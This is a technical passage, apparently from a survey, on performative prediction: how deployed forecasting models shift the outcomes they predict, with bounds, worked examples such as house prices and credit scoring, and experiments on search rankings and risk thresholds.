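2. From the third world to the passive one. Nobody acts in either, but their histories differ by D_t. If the passive environment passes on at most λ times any difference in its state, this distance is at most λD_t.

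So D_{t+1} ≤ λD_t + s. Applying this T times gives

D_T ≤ s(1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(T−1)) = s(1 − λ^T)/(1 − λ),

or sT if λ = 1.

In an invented example, a website forecasts a house-price index that starts at 1, and buyers who act on the forecasts add at most s = 0.02 to it each month. If λ = 0.9, a tenth of any earlier rise fades each month. If λ = 1.1, rising prices attract more buyers, so an earlier rise grows by a tenth each month even if nobody reads another forecast.

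| λ | Limit after 1 month | After 5 months | After 20 months | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.40 | None |
| 1.1 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1.15 | None |

The three cases are still close together after five months, but after 20 months the limit is more than six times as large at λ = 1.1 as at λ = 0.9.

The derivation averages the action over deployed histories, which nobody has seen before launch. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing a different third world, in which the history is passive but people act on the latest forecast. Then s is an average over passive histories, as in the one-step bound, but λ has to describe an environment in which people act on forecasts, and their actions may depend on the state.

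λ can also exceed 1 for a trivial reason. Suppose today's outcome is 0.4 times yesterday's plus 0.4 times the one before, plus noise. The state then has to contain two days. If the latest outcome rises by 1, the next day's state contains that rise and a new one of 0.4, so the state has moved by 1.4 in total. The one-step λ is 1.4, yet the effect dies out, eventually shrinking by about 14% a day.

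Rudolf and Schweizer (2015), in *Perturbation theory for Markov chains via Wasserstein distance*, prove a bound for this case. They study processes whose next state depends only on the current one, and bound how far a faster, approximate simulation drifts from an exact one. Their bound requires only that a difference shrink to at most Cρⁿ times its original size after n steps, for some ρ below 1. The limit on the accumulated shift is then C times the formula above, with ρ in place of λ. They also show that the bound can't be improved in general for an autoregressive model, in which each value is a multiple of the last plus noise.

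### From accumulated shift to loss

A bound on the loss at step T needs the same two Lipschitz conditions as when the features move: a constant K for the forecast as the state changes, and a constant L for the loss as either the forecast or the outcome changes. If the state is simply the latest outcome, the feedback gap at step T is at most

L · (K · D_{T−1} + D_T),

with the limits derived above in place of D_{T−1} and D_T. At the first step D_0 is zero and the limit on D_1 is s, so this reduces to the one-step bound.

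The bound can be very loose. Suppose the index follows the λ = 0.9 case exactly, and the website has learned to forecast 0.9 times the current index plus a constant. In month 20 the bound on its absolute error is 0.9 × 0.17 + 0.18, or about 0.33. But its forecast rises with the index, so the error never exceeds the 0.02 that buyers added in the latest month. A predictor that always forecasts the old average has K = 0 and a smaller bound of 0.18, which its error can reach.

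The same geometric sum appears in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. Some programs build a model of their environment and feed its predictions back into it to look several steps ahead, so small errors compound. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that if the model's one-step error is at most Δ in W1, its error after n steps of a fixed sequence of actions is at most Δ(1 + K + … + K^(n−1)), where K is the smaller of the Lipschitz constants of the model and the real environment. A historical test in effect uses the passive world as a model of the deployed one, with s as its one-step error.

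Asadi and colleagues show that their bound is tight when the model is linear and deterministic. They also bound the total effect on rewards when later rewards count for less. If each month counts 90% as much as the month before, the weighted sum of all the shifts in the house-price example is at most 0.95 at λ = 0.9. At λ = 1.1 the sum is at most 18. It remains finite because 0.9 × 1.1 is below 1.

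### When many people use the same model

An evaluator who tests an app with one account will find almost no feedback. If κ is 0.3 minutes per 1% of drivers, one driver among 10,000 changes the average trip by 0.003 minutes, but 2,000 drivers following the same advice can change it by 6 minutes. The bound therefore has to use the total action of everyone who responds.

Schmitt represents adoption with a level m between 0 and 1, the share of users, capital or traffic that the predictor affects. The action becomes π(f, H, m), and the small-feedback bound applies to one fixed m at a time. He recommends reporting a "crowding curve", which plots deployed performance against m.

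Multiplying one user's effect by the number of users gives the total only if the effects add up, and on roads they often don't. In the simulations in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, emissions in Rome under heavy traffic were lowest when 20% of drivers used Bing Maps or when 40% used Google Maps. With more users, emissions rose to as much as 9.1% above the level with no users for Bing Maps and 2.2% above it for Google Maps. A slope measured at 10% adoption would have had the wrong sign at 100%. Competition between apps doesn't necessarily help, since the routes that different services recommended overlapped by 76% on average, and simulations that mixed the services gave similar results.

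In financial markets, adding up individual effects can greatly overstate the total. *Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 7.7 million orders from institutional investors in US stocks. It found that the combined price effect of orders on the same stock and day was best fitted by roughly the square root of the net order (purchases minus sales). Under this square-root law, with a daily volatility of 2%, 100 funds that each buy 0.01% of daily volume together move the price by 0.2%, while adding up their separate effects would give 2%. If half of them sell instead, the average effect is zero. The fit explained only about 0.35% of the variation in daily price moves, so it describes averages and is of little use for predicting the move on any particular day.

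Whether orders cancel depends on how similar the traders' signals are. Bucci and colleagues estimate a correlation of about 0.025 between the buy-or-sell decisions of different asset managers. That sounds negligible, but its effect grows with the number of traders. The table shows the typical size of the net order (its standard deviation), in multiples of one order, if all orders are equally large and buying and selling are equally likely:

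| Number of orders | Independent | Correlation of 0.025 | All identical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 19 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,584 | 10,000 |

Funds that follow the same model are close to the case in the last column. Schmitt cites August 2007 as the standard real example. Many quantitative funds with similar strategies lost money at the same time that month.

Correlated orders also violate the elasticity assumption for a single fund. In the data, the price rise that accompanied a purchase did not shrink to zero with the size of the order, because other investors tended to be buying too. If the fund counts only its own order as the action, no finite κ covers this rise. The fund has to include the others' orders in the action or use a bound that starts above zero.

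Adoption can raise λ as well as s. Suppose the index has λ = 0.9 without the website, and a share m of buyers follow the website's forecasts. These buyers add 0.2m to the index each month, plus 0.4m for every unit by which the index already exceeds its usual level. With the website, λ = 0.9 + 0.4m and s = 0.2m. The long-run shift, s/(1 − λ), is 0.02/0.06, or about 0.33, at 10% adoption. At 20% it is 0.04/0.02 = 2, six times as large. At 25%, λ reaches 1 and the index never settles.

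### Populations that remember earlier models

The work on retraining described earlier assumes that a model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop this assumption. In their framework, the next distribution is Tr(d; θ), where d is the current distribution and θ the deployed model. They call the response ε-jointly sensitive if

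W1(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ ε · W1(d, d′) + ε · ‖θ − θ′‖.

The constant ε therefore limits both how much of an old shift persists (the role of λ) and how much new shift a change of model adds. If ε is below 1 and the lender keeps the same model, the population eventually settles on one distribution. The settled distributions for two models differ by at most ε/(1 − ε) per unit of difference between the models. For models one unit apart, an immediate shift of 0.5 can grow to 1 when ε = 0.5, and a shift of 0.9 can grow to 9 when ε = 0.9.

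Memory also makes retraining less stable. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges if ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where β and γ are the smoothness and strong convexity of the loss. For squared loss, this condition is ε < 1/2, compared with ε < 1 for a population without memory. In their example, each outcome is 1 + ε × (the previous outcome) + ε × (the forecast), and retraining sets the forecast equal to the previous outcome. Each outcome is therefore 1 + 2ε × (the previous outcome). With ε = 0.6 and a start at 1, the outcomes are 2.2, 3.6, 5.4 and grow without limit. Without memory, they would be 1.6, 2.0, 2.2 and would settle at 2.5.

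A model's loss now depends on what came before it, so Brown and colleagues redefine the optimal model as the one with the lowest loss once the population has settled. The bound on its distance from a stable model is 1/(1 − ε) times the earlier bound, or ten times as large at ε = 0.9. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this strategy deploys a single model permanently, although the problem has the form of a Markov decision process, in which each choice also affects the situation for later choices. A planned sequence of different models might do better.

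People may also respond late because they learn about a model late. Brown and colleagues consider k groups of equal size. The first group responds to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. Retraining then converges under the old condition, ε < γ/β. The lender can also wait k rounds between retrainings, until every group has caught up.

They simulated three such groups with the credit records that Perdomo and colleagues had used. At ε = 1 and ε = 25, waiting reduced the number of retrainings needed for the model to settle but increased the total number of rounds. At ε = 25, the quickest group received about 2.4% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds. Waiting reduced this gap only to 2.1%, so it did little to help the groups that hear last.

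A population can also respond to a model gradually. If a fraction δ of its data updates each round to reflect the current model and the rest stays as it was, keeping one model for n rounds produces a share 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the model's eventual shift. At δ = 0.1, 10% of the shift has occurred after the first round and 65% after ten. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Brown and colleagues simulated δ = 0.7 and found that retraining fell into repeating cycles when ε was large.

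All these results assume a fixed response rule and depend on how sensitive it is. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify in practice that such a rule exists, let alone to measure its sensitivity.

### Learning from people who have already reacted

So far we have assumed that the developer sees the whole distribution. In practice, a company often tries a model on some users, retrains it on their data and then wants to know how well it would work for everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routing app tested in San Francisco before its release to the whole Bay Area. The trial users have reacted to several versions of the app, so they no longer resemble the people who haven't seen it.

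Their main theorem limits how much worse a model does on the original population than the best available model would. With a sample of n records and T rounds of training, the limit in its W1 form is the sum of three terms:

1. L · (log(C₁/δ) / (C₂n))^(1/ν), for the difference between the original sample and the population.
2. L · A · R · r · (λ^(T−1) − 1)/(λ − 1), for the accumulated reactions in the sample, with λ = ε(1 + A).
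3. (2FL/√n) · (12J + √(2 ln(1/δ))), for the usual risk of fitting a model to chance patterns.

The limit holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Each record contains ν values, and R is the largest possible distance between two records. The best model changes by at most A per unit of shift in the data, and r is the largest share of the sample that changes in any round. F is the largest possible forecast, J measures how varied the available models are, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the space of possible records.

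The second term contains the same geometric sum as before. In Brown and colleagues' notation, A is β/γ, so the reactions stop compounding under the same condition that makes retraining converge. The term is zero at T = 1 because the model was trained only on data from people who had not yet reacted. More data shrinks the other two terms, but the second shrinks only if a smaller share of people react. Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

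German employment records illustrate the theory. Job centres often give training places to people with a high predicted risk of long unemployment, and if the training works, the prediction is wrong. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one changed feature 14 days later, so r is about 3%. With 95% confidence, a related bound limits the gap between a retrained model's log loss on the population and on its training data to 0.3. Reactions account for 0.29 of this and sampling for 0.01.

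A limit of 0.3 is fairly loose, because a forecast of 50% for everyone has a log loss of only 0.69. The sampling part looks optimistic, because the first term of the main theorem shrinks very slowly when each record has 28 features. The calculation also treats every changed record as a reaction, though some people's circumstances would have changed anyway. Rodemann and colleagues offer the calculation only as an illustration, because a real application would need records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable.

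A second exercise, with 41,585 people, simulated training for those with the highest predicted risk, varying the share trained from 1% to 50% and assuming that the training always worked. The bound grew as more people received training. Here the whole population reacts, not only the sample. In the worst case, the trial users behave as forecast, which makes the model look accurate, and then everyone else does the opposite of what it predicts.

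The paper's practical advice is to use the first model, trained before anyone reacted, and to estimate from the later rounds what share of the population will react. This gives the tightest guarantee when nothing is known about how people respond, but not necessarily the lowest error. If everyone reacts much as the trial users did, a retrained model may well be more accurate.

### Outside drift mixed with the model's effect

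Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine outside drift with the effect of the deployed model. The data in round t follow a mixture,

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) · D(θ) + α_t · P_t,

where D(θ) responds to the model, P_t changes on its own, and α_t is the share of the data that comes from P_t.

The unresponsive share makes retraining more stable. Each round now multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most (1 − α_t)εβ/γ, so if half the data never respond, the bound guarantees convergence for sensitivities up to twice as large. For example, retraining diverged on the road where trips average 150 − 1.5θ minutes after a forecast of θ. If half of the app's records come from another road, where trips average 60 minutes whatever the app publishes, and the app issues one forecast for both, retraining from 52 gives 66, 55.5 and 63.4, and settles at 60.

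The drawback is that the stable model moves whenever P_t does. For a constant share α, Lee and Zrnic limit each move to

αβ/(γ − β(1 − α)ε) · W1(P_t, P_{t+1}).

If roadworks raise the second road's average from 60 to 70 minutes, this limit is 20 minutes. The stable forecast rises by only about 3 minutes, because a higher forecast shortens trips on the first road. The limit would be exact if a higher forecast lengthened those trips.

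Since no fixed model stays best, Lee and Zrnic measure regret, the total extra loss compared with using each round's stable model. Under their conditions, the regret from retraining is at most a constant times the initial distance from the stable model plus the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining therefore works well when outside conditions change slowly but can fail when they change quickly.

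They checked this in a simulation based on the credit records of 30,000 people. When the outside part of the data changed at random every round, regret was lower if that part's share shrank quickly. When the outside part stayed fixed, regret was lower if its share remained large. The researchers chose how applicants responded and how the data drifted, so the simulation tests the theory's logic but doesn't show how common either situation is.

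Lee and Zrnic assume a population without memory, and Brown and colleagues assume a fixed rule for how the population responds. The recursion D_{t+1} ≤ λD_t + s allows for both memory and outside drift, as long as λ and s hold at every step. Roadworks or a recession would affect the passive and deployed worlds alike, so they add nothing to the recursion unless they change λ or s.

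## Measuring elasticity

In the examples so far, κ was given. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate it, and usually can't do so from a deployed system's log of features, forecasts and outcomes, however long the log is.

### What a log leaves open

Suppose a school forecasts each student's final mark from last year's mark, x, and shows the forecast to teachers. Students do better when their teachers expect more of them, so the average final mark is 0.6x + 0.2 × the forecast. The school always forecasts 0.75x, which is correct, because 0.6x + 0.2 × 0.75x = 0.75x. But the log contains only one forecast for each value of x, so very different explanations fit it equally well. For a student with x = 60:

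| Explanation | Average final mark | With the usual forecast of 45 | With a forecast of 55 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The forecast has no effect | 0.75x | 45 | 45 |
| The true one | 0.6x + 0.2 × forecast | 45 | 47 |
| Only the forecast matters | 1 × forecast | 45 | 55 |

If the action is the number of marks the school adds to a forecast, κ could be 0, 0.2 or 1, and the log contains no evidence for one of these values over the others.

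Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that this problem arises whenever the forecast is a fixed function of the features and has some effect on the outcome. The log then doesn't determine that effect without further assumptions. In their simulation with US Census income records, a model that received the forecast as an extra input attributed everything to the forecast, as in the last row of the table. When the simulation switched to a different predictor, this model did worse than one that ignored the forecasts.

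Ignoring the forecasts also increases error. For squared loss and a linear effect κ, their result implies that the expected error of a model trained only on features rises by κ² times the average squared difference between the old and new forecasts. If the school's new forecasts differ from its old ones by 10 marks, the expected error rises by 0.2² × 10² = 4 squared marks.

### When a log is enough

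The same paper gives three conditions under which a log does reveal the effect.

The simplest is randomness in the forecasts. If the school adds a random number to each forecast, students with the same x get different forecasts, and the school can compare how they do. Some systems already add such noise to protect privacy. In the simulations, even a little noise was enough. However, the school only learns how students respond to forecasts that the noise could have produced, so with noise of a few marks it can't learn how they would respond to a forecast 30 marks higher. Randomness can also be unacceptable. For a lender it could mean random interest rates, which Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang say current rules for lending institutions prevent.

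The deployed predictor can also be a more complex function of the features than their direct effect on the outcome, a case called overparameterisation. Suppose the school forecasts 0.65x + 0.001x², where x is last year's mark, and average final marks are then 0.73x + 0.0002x². If the direct effect of last year's mark is linear, the x² term in final marks must come from the forecast, and 0.0002 ÷ 0.001 gives the correct effect of 0.2. The weakness of this method is that it assumes linearity. If the forecast had no effect and final marks naturally followed the same slight curve, which adds only 2 marks at x = 100, the logged data would be the same.

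Finally, the forecast can be discrete, as when the school flags every student with x below 50 as at risk. Students at 49.9 and 50.1 are nearly the same except for the flag, so a jump in final marks between them measures the flag's effect. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It measures the effect only near the cutoff, so applying the result to a student at 20 requires assuming that a flag has the same effect on everyone. The design also fails if somebody can choose which side of the cutoff a student lands on, as New York's teachers did when they graded their own students' exams.

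All of this assumes that one person's forecast doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. That may be roughly true for students, but it is false for drivers who share a road.

### A randomised test

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that developers can run before they train a predictor, while they are still collecting outcomes. For a yes-or-no forecast of a yes-or-no outcome, it works as follows:

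1. For each person, toss a fair coin to choose the forecast, whatever the person's features.
2. Treat the forecast as real and wait for the outcome.
3. Count the "yes" and "no" outcomes in each of the two groups.
4. Apply a standard test of whether the two rates differ, such as the chi-squared test, and report an effect if the p-value is at most 0.05.

Assigning forecasts by coin flip makes the groups alike, on average, in everything but the forecast. Comparing people who got different forecasts from a real predictor would be misleading, because a good predictor gives different forecasts to people whose outcomes would have differed anyway.

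Let p₀ and p₁ be the two groups' outcome rates, p their average and n the number of people in each group. The chi-squared statistic is then, on average, about

n(p₁ − p₀)² / (2p(1 − p)),

and it has to reach 3.841 for a p-value of 0.05. Solving for n gives the paper's formula for the sample size:

n = 3.841 × 2p(1 − p) / (p₁ − p₀)².

| Outcome rates in the two groups | People needed per group |
| --- | --- |
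| 40% and 60% | 48 |
| 49% and 51% | 4,800 |
| 49.5% and 50.5% | 19,200 |
| 1% and 2% | 1,130 |

This sample size is too small for reliable detection, although Gower-Winter and Krempl present it as the minimum. An average result would only just reach the cutoff, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. Detecting the effect 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many people.

For any fixed sample size, some effects are too small to detect, and the paper calls these cases regions of indistinguishability. With 1,000 people per group and rates near 50%, the smallest detectable difference is about 4.4 percentage points by the paper's formula. In simulations, ten people per group were enough to detect a difference when the two rates were far apart, but 10,000 were too few when the rates were nearly equal.

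Few real datasets are available for trying the test. Gower-Winter and Krempl used records from the online fashion shop ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items on its page at random. They treated placement on the left or right as the forecast and a click as the outcome. The test found an effect in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that, in random subsamples, the test detected it only 5% of the time with 1,000 records, no better than the false alarm rate, and 52% of the time with 100,000.

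Clicks were very rare, so the researchers also tried discarding most of the records without a click. This raised the detection rate at 1,000 records to 23%. The method is reasonable for detecting an effect but not for measuring κ, because it changes the click rates.

An alternative is to deploy a predictor and monitor whether its accuracy changes. Gower-Winter and Krempl compared their test with a monitoring method in simulations where only wrong forecasts altered outcomes. The monitoring method was less consistent, partly because an accurate predictor makes few wrong forecasts. They had to rebuild that method from a written description, so the comparison may not be quite fair to it. An older problem with monitoring is that outside drift can look like an effect of the predictor.

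The coin-toss test can miss effects that cancel out. If a "yes" forecast raises the chance of the outcome by 10 points for half of all people and lowers it by 10 points for the rest, the two coin-toss groups have the same overall rate and the test detects no effect. Comparing the groups within each kind of person would reveal the effect, but each comparison would include fewer people. The paper suggests that it may be inappropriate to deploy a predictor where its effects are subtle and tests are too costly or unethical, as they may be in a hospital, unless some other method can detect the effects.

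### From a difference to a slope

Detecting an effect doesn't yet give κ, which also depends on how much the action changed. Take the crowdfunding website again, and suppose it has many campaigns that would succeed half the time if it announced 50%. It randomly announces 45% for some of them and 55% for the others. With n campaigns in each arm, the 95% margin of error for the difference in success rates is

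1.96 × √(2 × 0.25/n).

Estimating the difference in outcome rates to within 0.01 requires about 19,200 campaigns per arm. Suppose 49% of campaigns succeed in one arm and 51% in the other. Dividing the 0.02 difference in outcome rates by the 0.1 difference in actions gives an estimated slope of 0.2. The margin is divided by 0.1 too, so the slope is 0.2 give or take 0.1. Even with more than 38,000 campaigns in total, the range runs from 0.1 to 0.3, a factor of three.

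A bigger contrast needs far fewer campaigns. If the website announced 25% and 75%, about 770 campaigns per arm would give the same margin of 0.1 on the slope. But it would mislead backers more, and the result would be an average over a wide range of announcements, so the response could be much steeper in part of that range.

When outcomes are continuous, comparing averages can miss part of the shift, since W1 may be larger than the change in the mean. Calculating W1 from the two samples tends to overstate the shift, because two finite samples differ even if they come from the same distribution. Suppose travel times are spread evenly over a 20-minute range. With 100 mornings in each arm, the W1 distance between the samples would average about 0.9 minutes even if the app had no effect.

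Interference can bias the estimate either way. If backers have a fixed amount to spend, campaigns announced at 55% may take money from those announced at 45%. The experiment would then find a difference, even though raising every announcement to 55% might not help any campaign. By contrast, if only half of all commuters see a traffic forecast, both halves are in the same traffic and have the same travel times, so the experiment finds no difference however much the forecast has slowed the road. Experimenters can avoid this by randomising whole days, as Google did in its ten-city experiment.

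### Why the estimate is not a ceiling

Even a perfect experiment would measure only an average slope for the actions it tried, while the elasticity assumption has to hold for every history and every feasible action. Suppose that 10% of campaigns have a slope of 2 and the rest have a slope of 0. The average is 0.2, as in the experiment, but a limit that used 0.2 for the responsive campaigns would be ten times too low.

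The estimate is more useful as a lower bound on κ. The largest slope can't be smaller than the average, which is probably at least 0.1, so a κ that covers every campaign is probably at least 0.1 too. The upper end of the interval, 0.3, doesn't bound κ from above, because it only allows for chance in estimating the average. More data would move it toward 0.2, and so further from 2.

The steepest slope found among many small groups of campaigns can be mostly noise. If the website split its campaigns into 100 equal groups, each would have 192 campaigns per arm, and the margin of error on each slope would be about 1. The largest of the 100 estimates would typically be around 1.5 even if the true slope were 0.2 in every group. An evaluator who saw a slope of 1.5 would need a new experiment on that group to find out whether its true slope was that steep.

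Subdividing the data also can't show how backers would respond to announcements the website never tried, or how the response will change as people learn new ways to react and adoption grows.

### Performative power

Performative power, P, replaces the slope with the largest average distance by which a firm could move people's data. Hardt and colleagues measure that distance from the data under the firm's current predictor. The evaluator chooses the distance metric and whether the data are features, outcomes or both.

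P also bounds W1, because pairing each person's data before and after a switch of predictor is a valid coupling. The distribution under any alternative predictor is therefore within P of the current one, and by the triangle inequality, any two deployable predictors produce distributions at most 2P apart.

The factor of 2 is sometimes needed. If the crowdfunding website now announces 50% for every campaign and κ is 0.2, switching to 0% or to 100% would move the success rate by 0.1, so P is 0.1. The success rate would be 40% if the website announced 0% and 60% if it announced 100%, a difference of 0.2, which is twice P.

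P is a maximum over predictors, so an experiment with one predictor gives only a lower bound on it. κ has the same weakness, but P doesn't require us to assume a linear response or measure the size of an action.

Hardt and colleagues showed that existing studies can supply such lower limits. They used a study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, which measured the jump in clicks at the point where an advertisement's ranking score is just high enough to move it from the second slot to the first. The first slot brought 0.0048 more clicks per display, or 21% of the average click rate in the second slot. If the advertisements one person sees don't affect what other people click, P is at least 0.0048 for a search engine that could swap the advertisements in these two slots.

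### Experiments on search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, made the first direct measurement of performative power. They were motivated by the European Commission's case against Google, which ended in a €2.42 billion fine for favouring Google's own shopping service in search results. They had no control over Google's ranking, so they wrote a Chrome extension that rearranged the results page before the user saw it.

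For each search, the extension randomly chose Google's own arrangement or one of six changes, such as swapping the first two results or hiding advertisements and shopping boxes. Making the change took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay for users to notice. Repeating a search gave the same arrangement, so people couldn't discover the change by reloading. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded clicks from each person's first four days, when people might have been conscious of the study, and clicks where the extension had not reliably identified the results. That left 45,625 clicks, nearly all on Google.

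| Change to the page | Click rate of Google's first result | Fall per place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43% | |
| Moved down one place | 24% | 19 points |
| Moved down two places | About 16% | 13.5 points |

P is therefore at least 0.27 for a click on that result. An evaluator would use the last column for κ if the action were the number of places moved. A slope measured from the larger move would be too low for the smaller one, as with orders in financial markets. On searches that normally show a shopping box, moving the first result down one place and adding boxes and advertisements above it cut its clicks by 66%.

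Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks, so Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt describe all these rankings as close to performatively stable. Developers who judged a ranking only by whether its top result got the most clicks would see little reason to change it. Google's order still had some merit, since its first choice got more clicks in the top position than other results did there.

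The researchers contacted participants personally or by email, so the sample may not represent all users. But the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place move in the United Kingdom. A bigger limitation is the assumption that a rearranged search doesn't change how someone behaves in later searches. This is plausible for occasional small swaps, but the experiment can't measure what would happen if Google always ranked results badly and people learned to scroll further or stopped using it. Larger changes are also hard to test. An experiment on Bing, included in the Commission's case, had to stop after a week because the results had become noticeably worse.

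Extending the measurement from one page to a whole market requires more numbers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suppose that a site gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, and 70% of those while it ranks first or second. The first result lost 44% of its clicks when it moved down one place, and the second lost 39%. Such a move would then reduce the site's search visitors by between 0.8 × 0.7 × 39% and 0.8 × 0.7 × 44%, or about 22% to 25%.

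In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested an action that wasn't on the list in 2023, showing the AI-written summaries that Google now places on many result pages. They assigned each of 1,065 people in the United States, rather than each search, to one version of Google for two weeks. This let them check whether the summaries affected how often people searched, and they found no change.

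Summaries appeared for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw them clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid them. Clicks on other searches did not differ between the groups, which suggests that the summaries caused the difference. Averaged over all searches, the effect is a reduction of about 0.1 clicks per search. The estimated reduction on the affected searches was 39.8% in a June 2026 revision, according to PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%*.

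A third group faced the most drastic change in the experiment: they were supposed to use only Google's conversational AI Mode. Many of these participants left the study, and many tried to get around the restriction with other extensions. The data on this group are therefore the least reliable, and Agarwal and Sen treat them as exploratory.

### Fitting a model of the response

No experiment can try every action, so an evaluator may want to extrapolate from those it tried. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a procedure from Lin and Zrnic in which developers deploy a random selection of models, record how the data change, and choose the best-fitting rule from a family of response rules. They can then use that rule to estimate the loss other models would have if deployed. The same rule would give a value for κ or ε.

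The estimate can be wrong because of limited data, or because the true response isn't in the chosen family. Only the first error shrinks as the data grow. Suppose a lender gives a feature a weight of θ = 0.5 in its risk model, and applicants lower that feature by 0.1 on average. Responses of 0.2θ and 0.4θ² both fit this exactly. If the lender doubles the weight to 1, the first rule predicts a shift of 0.2 and the second predicts 0.4. More data from applicants responding to the original weight couldn't distinguish the two rules, but a trial of a second weight could.

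Theory about why people respond can narrow the family. Björkegren and colleagues estimated the costs of changing behaviour by paying people to do it. *Microfoundation inference for strategic prediction* instead infers those costs by comparing the population before and after it encounters a model, using optimal transport, the calculation behind W1, to match the two. The method assumes that people make best responses, and its estimates are unreliable if they don't. The paper proves how fast the estimate converges and tests it on credit-scoring data.

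Data for checking such models hardly exist. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has deployed a range of models and recorded the distribution that followed each one. One reason they give is that such a dataset would cover only the models somebody had tried and would be tied to those models' particular parameters, so researchers couldn't use it to study a different kind of model. Collecting it could also be expensive or unethical, and it could be very slow because borrowers may take years to change their finances and years more to repay or default. Most experiments in the field therefore take an ordinary dataset and add an invented response, as the credit simulations did.

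According to the survey, the problem is easier when only outcomes respond to the forecast. It mentions two studies with real data of this kind, but neither dataset is public. For yes-or-no forecasts and outcomes, the response then consists of two probabilities for each set of features: the chance of the outcome after a "yes" and the chance after a "no". Estimating them still requires a record of which forecast each person received. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang found that benchmark datasets rarely include this, although an organisation that already stores features and outcomes could add it with little effort.

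## Guarantees when elasticity is large or unknown

Lower limits on κ are easier to find by experiment than upper limits, and even a valid upper limit can be too large to be useful. If the bound allows an expected error of 4 minutes to grow to 60, a town learns little from it. Developers in this position can change their predictor in small steps and measure the loss after each, plan for the worst of many possible responses, or settle for a weaker guarantee that holds however people respond.

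### Changing a threshold in small steps

A small change to a predictor needs only a small allowance for people's response, even if a large change would need an enormous one. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds a procedure on this idea. The procedure keeps the predictor fixed and adjusts only a threshold λ for acting on its forecasts. Raising λ makes decisions more cautious and never increases the loss on any record. At the highest value, λ_safe, the loss is zero.

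In the main example, a lender automatically accepts applicants whose forecast risk of serious delinquency is at most 1 − λ, and human reviewers look at the rest. The loss is the share of all applicants who are accepted automatically and then become delinquent.

The procedure requires a limit on how fast the losses shift, but not on how fast the data shift. Suppose the lender changes the threshold in use but calculates the losses with one fixed threshold. The distribution of those losses must then move by at most g, in W1, per unit of change in the threshold in use. If the data are ε-sensitive and the loss is L-Lipschitz, g = Lε is always large enough. A smaller g may be enough, because the data can change without changing the losses.

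The procedure works as follows:

1. Deploy λ_safe and collect n records once people have responded.
2. On those records, calculate the average loss that each lower threshold would have had. Choose the lowest λ for which average loss + c + τ · (current λ − new λ) ≤ α.
3. Deploy the new threshold, collect n fresh records and repeat step 2. Stop when a step is smaller than a preset minimum.

Here α is the highest acceptable expected loss, c allows for sampling error, and τ is a safety margin that must be at least g. When people respond to the new threshold, the expected loss at that threshold can rise by at most g times the step. The rule leaves room for a rise of τ times the step, so the loss stays at or below α.

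In an invented example, the lender accepts applicants up to a forecast risk of *b*, and a higher *b* attracts more gaming. Applying a cutoff of *a* to the resulting records gives a loss of 0.5a(1 + b), so g is 0.5. The lender wants a loss of at most 20%. On records from before any gaming, a cutoff of 40% has a loss of exactly 20%, but deploying it would raise the loss to 28%. With τ = 0.5 and enough records to ignore sampling error, the procedure approaches the right cutoff from the safe side:

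| Round | New cutoff | Loss on current records | Margin | Loss after applicants respond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 27.3% | 16.4% | 3.6% | 17.4% |
| 3 | 29.6% | 18.8% | 1.2% | 19.2% |
| 4 | 30.3% | 19.6% | 0.4% | 19.8% |

The cutoffs approach 30.6%, the highest one that keeps the loss within 20%.

Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold the procedure deploys has an expected loss of at most α. The last threshold also has a loss of at least α − Δα, so it isn't much more cautious than necessary. Δα equals 2c plus 2τ times the minimum step. A larger margin therefore requires a smaller minimum step, and possibly many more rounds, to get equally close to α.

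One test of the procedure used public credit records, with α = 0.3, Δα = 0.082, δ = 0.1 and 2,000 records per round. Simulated applicants lowered their forecast risk by 0.3 whenever that was enough for automatic acceptance. With this response, g was at most 1.38. Applied once across the full range of λ, from 0 to 1, this bound would allow the loss to change by 1.38, more than the maximum possible change of 1. The bound was still useful when λ moved in small steps. The theorem allows up to 10% of runs to end with a loss outside the target range, but at τ = 1 and τ = 2 this almost never happened. As τ was reduced, the failure rate rose above 10% somewhere between τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.2.

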